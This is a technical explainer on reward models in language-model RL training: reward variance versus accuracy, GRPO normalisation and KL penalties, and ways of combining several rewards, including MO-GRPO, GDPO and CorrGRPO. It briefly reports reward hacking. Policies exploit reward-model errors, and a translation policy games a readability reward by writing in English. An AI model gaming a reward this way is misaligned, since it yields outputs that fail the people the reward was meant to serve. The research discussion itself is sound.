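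The next theorem shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy much more slowly than a very inaccurate one. For any starting policy with one logit per response, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward. Another reward model raises it quickly, even though its accuracy is at most 2 divided by the number of possible responses, or 0.2% if there are 1,000. The slow model ranks the responses correctly but gives them all scores between 0 and 1/T, where T can be arbitrarily large, so the variance of its scores is at most 1/T². The fast model gives a score of 1 to a single good response and tiny scores to the rest, in the wrong order. Its training time is roughly inversely proportional to the good response's starting probability, provided that the KL penalty is weak enough.

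The slow reward model in this proof is easy to fix, since multiplying its scores by T would remove the problem. Razin and colleagues mention a case that is harder to fix, in which a reward model gives its high scores to responses that the policy almost never produces. Such a model can have a wide range of scores but little variance under that policy, so whether it is slow depends on the policy.

A and C have almost equal variances under the reference policy. Under a weaker policy that gives y1 with probability 0.6, y2 with probability 0.399 and y3 with probability 0.001, A's variance is 0.24 and C's is 0.006, about 39 times smaller, because C separates y3 from the other two but gives those two nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues prove that changing the policy can also reverse which reward model trains faster, and that the difference can be extreme. In their example, one reward model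 gives 1 to a good response and −1 to everything else, and another does the same with a different good response. Each is fast for policies that already produce the response it scores 1 with reasonable probability and arbitrarily slow for policies that hardly ever do, even though all these policies start with the same average true reward.

A reward with higher variance at the start can still train a policy more slowly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compares training on the true reward with training on a proxy that wrongly gives a mediocre response a low score. The true reward has higher variance at first, but training on it moves the policy toward the mediocre response. Once the policy gives that response nearly every time, the variance collapses and training stalls. Training on the proxy moves the policy directly toward the best response.

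### The experiment with Pythia-2.8B

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on instruction data and then trained it with several reward models. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true reward, and trained five reward models on preferences it labelled. For these five, the share of training prompts with response pairs from the starting policy (on-policy pairs) ranged from 100% to 0%. The pairs for the other prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with responses from other models. To make a sixth reward model with perfect accuracy but low variance, they multiplied ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts.

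| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 1 | 1 |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 1 | 1 |

One set of experiments used RLOO, a policy gradient method that subtracts from each response's score the average score of the other responses sampled for the same prompt. The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on an imperfect reward model even raised the true reward more than training on ArmoRM, the model that defined the true reward.

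After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance, −0.283 with on-policy accuracy and −0.507 with off-policy accuracy. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was 0.940. These results appear to come from six reward models, because six items can produce the reported rank correlations and seven can't. With six independent points, a correlation of 0.834 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.98. Variance and on-policy accuracy rank the five trained models identically, so only the sixth model, which is artificial, helps distinguish variance from accuracy as an explanation for the gain.

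Their repetitions with Pythia-1B gave weaker correlations between variance and true gain:

| Experiment | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |
| Pythia-1B, another model as true reward | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
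| Pythia-1B, another normalisation | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.808 |

Variance predicted the gain in the training reward better, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.98. Concluding that both variance and accuracy matter seems safer than concluding that variance is the better guide to true reward.

The advantage of the faster models is also temporary. As training continues, the true reward levels off sooner with an imperfect reward model than with a more accurate one, and it may fall as the policy exploits the model's errors. At the same level of true reward, policies trained on accurate models had usually moved less from the starting policy. Comparing policies at equal KL from the starting policy would therefore favour the accurate models, while comparing them after a fixed number of steps can favour the fast ones.

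### What the normalisation held fixed

Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by a constant multiplies its reward variance by the square of that constant, so reward models need a common scale before their variances can be compared. Razin and colleagues sampled 10 responses to each of 500 prompts from the starting policy. For each reward model, they subtracted the mean of all 5,000 scores from each score and divided by the standard deviation of all 5,000.

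This fixes the total variance of every reward model's scores at 1. The total is the average variance within prompts plus the variance of the prompts' average scores, so a reward variance of 0.630 means that about 63% of the variation in scores is between responses to the same prompt. ArmoRM's reward variance is 0.256, so about three-quarters of the variation in its scores is between prompts.

The measure therefore depends on per-prompt offsets, which Bradley-Terry training does not determine. Over the two prompts of the running example, A's total variance is 0.61, but D's offset on the first prompt raises D's to 6.86. After normalisation, A has a reward variance of 1 and D has 0.09. The offset was harmless before normalisation, but now D's score gaps are less than a third as large as A's, so a fixed KL penalty restrains the policy trained with D more than the one trained with A.

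It also doesn't equalise the scale on individual prompts. The perfectly accurate model differs from ArmoRM only by a per-prompt scale, so its accuracy and its within-prompt Pearson correlation with ArmoRM are both 1. The policy still learns almost nothing from half of the prompts because their scores are nearly constant. Neither metric reveals this problem, though a real reward model is unlikely to fail in exactly this way.

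The alternative normalisation in the last row of the table divides each model's scores by the square root of its average reward variance. This removes the effect of the offsets and gives every model the same average variance at the start, so the lower bound no longer distinguishes them. The original variance measure still had a correlation of 0.936 with the gain in training reward, so something besides the average size of the gaps between scores, such as their distribution over prompts, must have contributed.

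In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that scaling up the rewards did not change the trends. They suggest that when reward variance is low, noise may dominate the gradient estimated from a few samples, and scaling amplifies that noise too. The Adam optimizer is probably another reason, because it largely cancels changes in the gradient's overall scale.

### How the training algorithm changes the answer

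The weight that a training algorithm gives to a sampled response is called its advantage. A positive advantage raises the response's probability and a negative one lowers it. RLOO's advantage is the score minus the group's mean, up to a constant factor that depends on the group size. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which is group normalisation. If the group contains one copy of each response in the running example, the advantages of y1, y2 and y3 are:

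| Reward model | Mean subtracted | Also divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A or D | −1, 0, 1 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| B | −3, 0, 3 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| C | −0.7, −0.6, 1.3 | −0.76, −0.65, 1.41 |

Mean subtraction removes only the per-prompt offset. Group normalisation also removes the scale, separately for each prompt, so A, B and D produce the same updates. C still produces different updates because its scores are spaced differently. The perfectly accurate model from the Pythia experiment would train the policy just as ArmoRM does if implementations didn't add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. This constant outweighs the standard deviation when scores are almost tied.

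With only two responses per prompt, group normalisation also removes the spacing between scores. The higher-scoring response gets 1 and the lower-scoring one gets −1, whatever the gap between their scores, so all four reward models produce the same updates.

In an appendix, Razin and colleagues repeat one of their experiments with GRPO, using four public reward models and three starting policies. The only group size they report is two responses per prompt. The table lists the gain in true reward under RLOO, followed by the gain under GRPO.

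| Reward model | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.176 / 0.131 | 0.280 / 0.290 | 0.105 / 0.150 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.148 / 0.067 | 0.278 / 0.281 | 0.124 / 0.159 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.173 / 0.101 | 0.320 / 0.274 | 0.097 / 0.139 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.108 / 0.080 | 0.274 / 0.279 | 0.101 / 0.140 |

RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all three policies, but it never gave the largest true gain under either RLOO or GRPO. It was also the least accurate on the policies' own responses. GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lowest variance for Pythia-1B but gave that policy the largest true gain under both algorithms. For Llama-3.2-1B, RM-Tulu-V2-8B gave the largest true gain under RLOO, while the differences under GRPO were within the variation between runs.

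The GRPO results support the claim that the best reward model depends on the starting policy, but they don't show that higher variance speeds up training once the algorithm has divided it out. RM-Gemma-2B gave the largest gain in its own scores under GRPO, but this gain is measured in the reward model's normalised points. If two reward models move the policy equally, the one with larger gaps within prompts will show the larger gain. The appendix doesn't include the artificial low-variance model, which would have been the clearest test of whether variance still matters.

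### Should the algorithm divide by the standard deviation?

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards acts as an adaptive step size. They study tasks where a response is either correct (1) or incorrect (0), so a policy that succeeds with probability p has a reward variance of p(1 − p). The division turns the gradient for a prompt into ∇p / √(p(1 − p)). They prove that the curvature of each prompt's objective is at most proportional to its reward variance. The gradient therefore changes slowly on a low-variance prompt, so the algorithm can safely take a larger step.

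The proof assumes exact gradients, one correct answer per question and no interference between the gradients of different prompts. Under these assumptions, multiplying the convergence bound for GRPO without division by the standard deviation by 2.5 times the average standard deviation gives the bound for GRPO. GRPO therefore has the better bound when the average is below 0.4, and the average can be at most 0.5. In the paper's experiments, interference was small at first but grew during training.

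With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths, the methods performed equally well for the first 100 iterations. By iteration 300, dividing by each prompt's standard deviation led by about 3 percentage points on easy questions and 7 on hard ones, and the gap then narrowed. A 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training questions showed no clear difference between the methods. The advantage seems to depend on prompts having very different success rates.

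The same weighting looks worse when the scores are noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds on a finding by Zichen Liu and others that dividing by the standard deviation of a group's scores gives extra weight to prompts where almost all responses are correct or almost all are incorrect. In a group of eight with one correct response, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division multiplies the advantages by about 3. With four correct responses, it multiplies them by 2. Liu and others proposed Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO without this division.

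Li and colleagues extend the argument to reward models by writing each score as true quality plus noise with variance τ². The variance of the scores in a group is then about Var(quality) + τ². If eight responses are equally good, their scores differ only by noise, but dividing by the group's standard deviation makes those differences count as much as real differences on another prompt, whereas subtracting only the mean leaves them small.

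They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, using a reward model's scores. Dropping the division raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with GPT-4o as the judge, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On the creative-writing part of another benchmark, it raised the win rate from 61.1% to 68.1%. With their own reward, which also favours diversity, dropping the division raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 3.5 points but lowered the creative-writing win rate by 0.9. The division made little difference on maths problems with exact checking. These results fit the noise explanation but don't show that noise is the cause, since dropping the division also changes the strength of the rewards relative to the KL penalty.

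Both arguments can be right. When answers are checked exactly, a small spread means the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails, and the rare exception is worth learning from. With a reward model, a small spread may only mean the responses are equally good. A developer who can estimate the noise in the scores, for example by comparing several reward models on the same responses, could check which case applies before choosing.

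Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, raise a different objection, that the division changes what the algorithm maximises. With correct-or-incorrect rewards, large groups and no KL penalty, GRPO maximises the average of 2 · arcsin(√p) over prompts, where p is the success rate on a prompt, instead of the average of p. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so an extra percentage point of success raises the objective about five times as much at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5. If the policy can learn to answer every question correctly, both objectives have the same optimum and training only takes a different path to it. If the policy has to trade some questions off against others, the optimum changes too. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the arcsine to plain p.

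When scores can take more than two values, the weight that GRPO gives to a prompt depends on more than the average score, because the same average can come with different standard deviations. Under A, a policy that always gives y2 and one that gives y1 or y3 with equal probability both average 1, but their standard deviations are 0 and 1.

### A fixed KL weight with normalised rewards

GRPO as Li and colleagues write it subtracts the KL penalty outside the normalised advantage, so the division changes the reward term but not the penalty. Let V(x) be the policy's average score on a prompt and s(x) its standard deviation. With large groups, the update follows

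∇V(x)/s(x) − β · ∇KL(x) = (1/s(x)) · [∇V(x) − β · s(x) · ∇KL(x)].

The brackets contain the ordinary gradient with a penalty weight of β · s(x). With β = 0.05, each nat of divergence subtracts 0.1 points on a prompt where the scores have a standard deviation of 2, and 0.001 points where it is 0.02. The penalty in points therefore varies between prompts even though β is fixed. When the responses to a prompt score almost alike, a trivial gain can move the policy as much as a large gain does on a prompt where the scores vary more.

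Training on a prompt comes to rest when

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/(β · s(x))),

where s(x) is the standard deviation under that same policy. At β = 2, this gives (0.29, 0.32, 0.39) for A, B and D, and (0.36, 0.23, 0.41) for C. A developer can therefore compare A and B at the same β, which is misleading without the division. Rescaling one prompt's scores no longer changes the result either, so if those scales correctly reflected how much each prompt matters, the policy ignores that information.

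The penalty can also fail as the policy becomes more certain. When the policy gives one response most of the time, s(x) shrinks, and so does the effective penalty β · s(x). For A, once β is below about 0.99, the policy doesn't settle until it gives a single response every time. Without the division by s(x), β = 0.9 would stop the policy with y3 at 57%. Small groups weaken this effect because their sampled responses are more often all the same, in which case the advantages are zero and only the penalty acts. Some developers, including Ge and colleagues, avoid the interaction by dropping the penalty on tasks with checkable answers. Dropping it is riskier with a learned reward model, because the penalty helps limit the effect of the model's errors.

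## What must be fixed before the scores of several reward models are combined?

Developers often train on several rewards at once, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. A change to one reward model's scores that would be harmless if the model were used alone can then alter the result, because it changes how much that model counts relative to the others. If the scores are combined in a weighted sum, each model can have its own offset, but the models' relative scales must be fixed. If the lowest score is used instead, the offsets must be fixed too.

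### Weighted sums

With a weight w_i for each model, the combined score is

R(x, y) = w_1 · r_1(x, y) + … + w_n · r_n(x, y).

Adding an offset c_i(x) to each model's scores raises R by w_1 · c_1(x) + … + w_n · c_n(x). This amount is the same for every response to the prompt, so it changes neither the response that best-of-N returns nor the best policy under a KL penalty. But multiplying one model's scores by a factor has the same effect as multiplying its weight by that factor.

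Suppose A to D in the running example measure only helpfulness, and a safety model S gives y1, y2 and y3 scores of 1.5, 1.4 and 0. The table gives the sum and the minimum of the equally weighted helpfulness and safety scores for each response.

| Helpfulness model | Sum with S | Sum selects | Minimum with S | Minimum selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5, 2.4, 2 | y2 | 0, 1, 0 | y2 |
| B | 1.5, 4.4, 6 | y3 | 0, 1.4, 0 | y2 |
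| C | 1.5, 1.5, 2 | y3 | 0, 0.1, 0 | y2 |
| D | 6.5, 7.4, 7 | y2 | 1.5, 1.4, 0 | y1 |

The sum with A is highest for y2, which is almost as safe as y1 and more helpful. D's offset adds five to every sum, so y2 is still highest with D. With B, going from y2 to y3 gains three points of helpfulness instead of the one gained with A. That is more than the 1.4 points of safety lost, so y3 has a higher sum than y2.

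A different weight can correct for B's scale. If safety has weight 1, the weighted sum with A selects y2 for any helpfulness weight between 0.1 and 1.4, and the sum with B selects it between 0.03 and 0.47. With C, no weight selects y2, because y1 has the highest sum below 0.75 and y3 has the highest sum above it. A weighted sum therefore depends on the spacing of each model's scores as well as on their scale. All four models have a pairwise accuracy of 1 on helpfulness, so testing each one for accuracy would not reveal that their sums with S select different responses.

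If a single reward model's scores are all multiplied by the same factor, a developer can cancel the factor by multiplying β by it. This doesn't work when the scores of two reward models are added and only one model has been rescaled. At β = 1, the best policy for A plus S gives the three responses probabilities of 0.32, 0.47 and 0.21. For B plus S at β = 3, the probabilities are 0.23, 0.36 and 0.41, because tripling β brings B's scores back to A's scale but also divides S's scores by three.

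### Minimum and product

Some developers take the minimum of the scores so that a high score on one property can't make up for a low score on another. This requires comparing helpfulness scores directly with safety scores. All of D's helpfulness scores are above S's safety scores, so the minimum is always the safety score, and helpfulness has no influence on the choice. Bradley-Terry training does not determine the offset that causes this.

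The scales must also be fixed before taking the minimum, even though A and B happen to select the same response in the table. If we add 1 to the scores of both A and S, the minimum still selects y2. If we then triple the helpfulness scores, they become 3, 6 and 9, so the minimum again equals the safety score for every response and the choice moves to y1. The only changes that always preserve the order of the minimums are those that apply the same strictly increasing function to every model's scores on a prompt.

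Unlike a sum, a product of scores keeps the responses in the same order when one model's scores are multiplied by a positive factor, because every product is multiplied by that factor. But adding an offset to one model's scores can change the order, which it can't do in a sum. The product with S selects y2 under both A and D. If we add 20 to A's scores, the products become 30, 29.4 and 0, and y1 wins. The scores must also be positive. Otherwise, two negative scores multiply to a positive one, and a response that is bad on both properties can win.

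| Rule | Changes that never alter the choice on a prompt | What the developer must fix |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A separate offset for each model; one positive factor shared by all models | Relative scales, and the spacing of each model's scores |
| Minimum | One strictly increasing transformation shared by all models | Relative offsets and scales, so that a score of 1 means the same for every model |
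| Product of positive scores | A separate positive factor for each model | Each model's zero, and the spacing of its scores |

The table covers choosing one best response. In training with a KL penalty, the size of the combined score also matters, so multiplying every model's scores by the same factor changes the policy unless the developer adjusts β to match. A developer who prefers to multiply the models' scores together can train on the logarithm of the product, which turns each model's factor into an offset that doesn't affect the policy.

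### The parallel with utilities

Economists face the same problem when they rank social outcomes by the utilities of different people. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1976), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, consider a planner who knows everyone's utility function and wants a single ranking of the alternatives. They use Amartya Sen's social welfare functional, a rule that turns a set of utility functions into a ranking. The sets of axioms they compare differ mainly in what the planner knows about the utilities. When reward models are combined, each model takes the place of a person and each response the place of an alternative.

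Economists distinguish two kinds of comparison between people. Under unit comparability, a planner can tell whether one person gains more than another loses, but not who is better off. Under level comparability, the planner can tell who is better off. A sum of utilities requires only unit comparability, just as a sum of scores requires only relative scales. Helping the worst-off person requires level comparability, because the planner must know who that person is.

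Maskin's *A Theorem on Utilitarianism* summarises a result by d'Aspremont and Gevers that if a planner can compare units of utility across people but not levels, a rule with several reasonable properties must add up the utilities. This gives some support for weighted sums when per-prompt offsets are arbitrary. The support is limited because those properties include treating all people alike, and a developer may have good reason to give safety more weight than style.

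Rescaling scores to the same range does not make them comparable. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024), a paper on AI systems that choose policies for a society, assumes that people scale their utilities to a fixed range when they report them, but warns that this does not imply the utilities are measurable or comparable. Likewise, if we rescale the scores of two reward models to run from 0 to 1, then 0 and 1 mark only the worst and best responses each model has scored. A score of 0 may mean a slightly clumsy response on one property and a dangerous response on another.

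*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) combines reward models learned from different groups of people using three welfare rules: the utilitarian average, the egalitarian minimum (the welfare of the worst-off group), and the Nash product. It proves that all three have the same statistical rate, so the choice of rule hardly affects how much data the method needs. But more comparisons of the same kind do not reveal a per-prompt offset, so a developer who uses the minimum or the product must still set the zero point by convention.

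### Normalising each reward separately

When developers use GRPO with several rewards, they usually add the rewards first and then apply group normalisation to the sum. The reward with the widest spread can then dominate training. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure this by the correlation between each reward R_i and the advantage. For large groups, it is

(σ_i² + X_i) / (σ · σ_i),

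where σ_i is the standard deviation of R_i, σ is that of the total reward, and X_i is the sum of R_i's covariances with the other rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated, this is σ_i/σ. Two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage. Dr. GRPO, the version without the division by the standard deviation, has the same correlations, since dividing the total by a constant cannot change them.

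Their remedy, MO-GRPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding:

advantage = Σ (R_i − mean of R_i) / (standard deviation of R_i).

If the K rewards are uncorrelated, each now has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage. The advantage also stays the same if we replace any R_i with a_i · R_i + b_i, where a_i is positive. Because each prompt is normalised separately, a_i and b_i may differ between prompts as well as between models. A, B and D therefore give the same advantages when combined with S, but C gives different ones because its scores are spaced differently.

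With three or more rewards, equal influence depends on the rewards being uncorrelated. If two of three rewards are copies of each other and the third is unrelated, the paper's formula gives each copy a correlation of 0.89 with the advantage, and the third reward a correlation of 0.45. Adding a second reward model for the same property therefore raises the weight of that property, even after normalisation.

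#### The translation experiment

Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The two rewards were BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and a readability score for Japanese text. The readability scores of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's translations had a standard deviation 2.4 to 3.4 times that of their BLEURT scores in each of the test set's four kinds of text. GPT-4o-mini then judged each trained model's translations against those of the untrained model.

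| Llama, English to Japanese | BLEURT | Readability | Win rate against untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability but lowered accuracy. The policy learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. One of its answers was an English sentence with a readability score of 0.99.

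Part of the failure came from the readability reward, which gave high scores to text in the wrong language. In the English-to-Chinese task, 68.7% of the outputs from Llama trained with GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% with MO-GRPO. GRPO's win rate was 33.2% and MO-GRPO's was 71.7%. Adding a large penalty for outputs in the wrong language corrected the reward and removed most of MO-GRPO's advantage. GRPO's share of non-Chinese outputs fell to 1.2%, and the win rates rose to 71.5% for GRPO and 74.0% for MO-GRPO.

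The failure was also less severe with other models. GRPO still beat the untrained model in 66.0% of comparisons for Sarashina, a Japanese model, and 53.0% for Qwen. With Qwen, MO-GRPO won 88.8% of comparisons, although BLEURT stayed at 0.67 and readability rose only from 0.66 to 0.67. The judge must therefore have responded to something that neither reward measures.

In a further test, the researchers estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and kept them fixed during training. This also prevented the policy from exploiting the readability reward, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within each group, though they warn that the statistics vary between kinds of text. Fixed statistics at least keep the trade-off between the rewards constant during training.

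*Two is better than one* (2026) found a similar benefit from normalising rewards separately before combining them, in this case the model's own certainty and a second reward based on clustering and format. With separate normalisation, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 73.0% on grade-school maths and stayed near its peak, but when the combined reward was normalised instead, its score peaked early and then fell.

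#### GDPO

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also normalises each reward within its group before adding. It then normalises the sums over the whole training batch, so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. Like MO-GRPO, it therefore tolerates a separate change of offset and positive scale for each reward model on each prompt. Developers must apply weights after the group normalisation, because it would cancel any weights applied earlier.

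The argument for GDPO concerns lost distinctions more than mismatched scales. Suppose a group contains two responses, each scored on two rewards that are either 0 or 1. If the total rewards are 0 and 1, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the totals are 0 and 2, although the second response is then better on both rewards. (The figures are 0.71 rather than 1 because the standard deviation here divides by n − 1.) Before the batch step, GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and 1.41 in the second.

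Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, extend this argument to continuous rewards for image captions. They prove that, with the other responses held fixed, a response's advantage under GRPO depends only on its total reward, so responses with different mixtures of accuracy, coverage and fluency can receive the same advantage. This is a defect only if the total does not reflect the developer's priorities, because a developer who has chosen the weights carefully wants responses with the same total to be treated equally.

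Normalising each reward separately can also lose distinctions. If a group of three responses gets (1, 1, 0) from one reward and (0, 0, 1) from the other, the normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel when added. Liu and colleagues claim that GDPO gives non-zero advantages in this case, but the advantages are all zero.

In experiments on calling software tools, one reward for correct calls ranged from −3 to 3 and another for correct format was 0 or 1. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy with 80.7% of answers correctly formatted, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy, but none of its answers had the correct format. This may be because dividing the total reward by its standard deviation enlarges format differences between equally correct responses, which otherwise stay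 small.

#### CorrGRPO

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the relative scales on purpose. Their advantage is

(total reward − mean total) / √(Σ ρ_lm),

where ρ_lm is the correlation between rewards l and m in the group, and the sum runs over all pairs, including each reward with itself. A small constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero. The numerator is the same as in GRPO, so the weights and scales of the rewards still determine which responses training favours. Only the denominator ignores scale.

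Within one group, CorrGRPO therefore multiplies GRPO's advantages by a positive factor, which leaves the direction of the reward gradient unchanged. The factor varies between groups, so the method changes how much each prompt counts in a batch. Adding a separate constant to each reward does not change CorrGRPO's advantages, but changing the relative scale of the rewards does. Multiplying all the rewards by a common factor multiplies the advantages by that factor. With a single reward, the denominator is 1, and the method only subtracts the mean.

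For a group with one copy of each response in the running example, the advantages of y1, y2 and y3 are:

| Scores added to S | GRPO | MO-GRPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or D | −1.27, 1.18, 0.09 | −0.45, 0.63, −0.19 | −1.01, 0.94, 0.07 |
| B | −1.32, 0.23, 1.09 | −0.45, 0.63, −0.19 | −5.36, 0.94, 4.42 |
| C | −0.71, −0.71, 1.41 | 0.02, −0.02, 0.00 | −10.9, −10.9, 21.8 |

The last row shows a risk in each of the newer methods. C and S have a correlation of −0.9999 on these responses. Under MO-GRPO they nearly cancel, so the policy learns almost nothing from the prompt. CorrGRPO gives the prompt a very large weight because the denominator is close to zero while the numerator is not.

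Hu and colleagues tested CorrGRPO on programming with seven rewards, including one for passing all tests (weight 0.60) and one for correct format (weight 0.05). A 7-billion-parameter model solved 24.1% of 228 held-out problems when trained with CorrGRPO, compared with 16.2% with GDPO and 15.8% with GRPO. The smallest model solved only two more problems with CorrGRPO than with GRPO. They also trained agents on one reward for completing the user's task and another for resisting malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. On a separate security benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model had a combined score of 47.9% with CorrGRPO and 31.4% with GRPO. On the benchmark used for training, however, an 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower with CorrGRPO (79.6%) than with GRPO (80.3%).

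These results suggest that keeping the developer's weights can work better than equalising the rewards. They don't show that the correlations are the reason it does, because the main comparisons lack a version of GRPO that only subtracts the mean. That version would also keep the weights and avoid dividing by the total's standard deviation.

### Dividing by the spread is a choice of weights

Within one group, normalising each reward and then adding the results gives the same advantages, apart from a constant, as a weighted sum with weights 1/σ_i, where σ_i is the standard deviation of reward i in the group. Normalising therefore replaces one set of weights with another. It assumes that a difference of one standard deviation in helpfulness is worth as much as one in safety, whatever those differences mean to a user.

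These weights also depend on the current policy. In the group above, the standard deviation is 0.82 for A and 0.68 for S, which gives helpfulness a weight of 0.84 relative to safety. If the policy later produces only y1 and y2, the standard deviation of A's scores is ten times that of S's, so the relative weight of helpfulness falls to 0.1. A 1-point gain in helpfulness then exactly cancels a 0.1-point loss in safety, and training favors neither response. The same happens whenever a group contains only two different responses and two equally weighted rewards rank them in opposite orders, however unequal the gaps are.

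Something similar may have happened when Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that prefers long answers with a reward for matching the length of a reference answer. With MO-GRPO, Llama's reward-model score barely changed, from 5.26 to 5.28, and its length score stayed at 0.42. GRPO raised the reward-model score to 5.56 and lowered the length score to 0.37. They call it optimal to stay close to the untrained model when two important rewards conflict, but this depends on how much each reward matters, since a developer might accept somewhat longer answers in exchange for better ones.

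Dividing by the spread can also amplify noise. Suppose three responses are all perfectly safe, but the safety model gives them 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00 because of small random errors. After normalisation these scores become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the responses' helpfulness scores are 2, 1 and 0, they become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and adding the two sets of scores cancels a real difference in helpfulness. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for a single reward. Other things being equal, the lower bound on the squared error of GRPO's gradient estimate for a prompt is inversely proportional to the reward variance. With several rewards, the division also gives the noisier one more weight within the same prompt.

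Normalisation can help when a reward varies widely because of noise. Ichihara and colleagues also ran a simulation with 50 possible actions and three rewards whose noise had standard deviations of about 10, 1 and 0.1. Dividing by the spread reduced the influence of the noisiest reward, and MO-GRPO learned faster than GRPO. Whether normalisation helps therefore depends on whether a wide spread comes from noise or from real differences in quality.

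Choosing weights after normalisation doesn't always give the intended priorities. Liu and colleagues trained a model with one reward for solving maths problems correctly and another for keeping each response within 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses were too long, because the length limit was much easier to satisfy than the maths. Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME, a maths competition, then rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. This conditional reward avoids having to weigh length against correctness for wrong answers, but it requires a threshold for what counts as correct.

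A more direct way to set the weights in a weighted sum is to ask people about trade-offs. In the running example, if a person prefers y2 to y3 overall, that preference implies that A's weight is less than 1.4 times S's. With many such comparisons, a developer could estimate the weights by logistic regression on the differences in each model's scores. These weights would reflect people's priorities and would not change as the policy changes.

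### Adding log-sigmoid scores as a logical AND

Wang and colleagues, who proposed the log-sigmoid of the centred score, also use it to combine rewards. They count a response as good on a property if it is better than that property's reference response. They want responses that are good on every property, so their training score is the logarithm of the probability that a response is good on all of them.

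Each reward model gives only the probability for its own property. To combine them, Wang and colleagues assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgement on each property is independent of the judgements on the others. The probability that all are good is then the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is

u(x, y) = Σ log σ(r_i(x, y) − r_i0(x)),

where r_i0(x) is model i's score for its reference response. Adding the transformed scores therefore corresponds to a logical AND.

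In their example, one response has a 0.9 probability of being good on each of two properties, while another has 0.45 on the first and 0.99 on the second. The raw Bradley-Terry scores, measured from the references, add up to 4.39 for both responses, so training on that sum at β = 1 favours neither. The probability of being good on both properties is 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second, so training on the transformed scores multiplies the first response's probability relative to the second by about 1.8.

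The independence assumption makes little difference here. However the two judgements are related, the first response is good on both properties with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and the second with a probability between 0.44 and 0.45. The assumption can matter in closer cases. For example, a response with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6 has a product of 0.36, slightly below the 0.38 for a response with 0.4 and 0.95. But if the same people approve of the 0.6 response on both properties, it is good on both with probability 0.6 and should clearly win, since the other response can reach at most 0.4.

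As with a single reward, per-prompt offsets cancel but the absolute scales must be right. An inflated scale still does less damage than in a raw sum. With y2 as the reference for both properties, A plus S and B plus S both select y2. However large the helpfulness scores become, y3's probability of being good on both properties cannot exceed its safety probability of 0.20, which is below y2's 0.25. The scale does affect the policy, however. At β = 1, y3's probability under the policy is 0.17 with A and 0.30 with B.

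The reference scores replace weights. If a developer lowers the reference for helpfulness, more responses count as helpful enough, and training concentrates on safety. A reference score may be easier to reason about than a weight, since the developer only has to decide what is good enough on each property.

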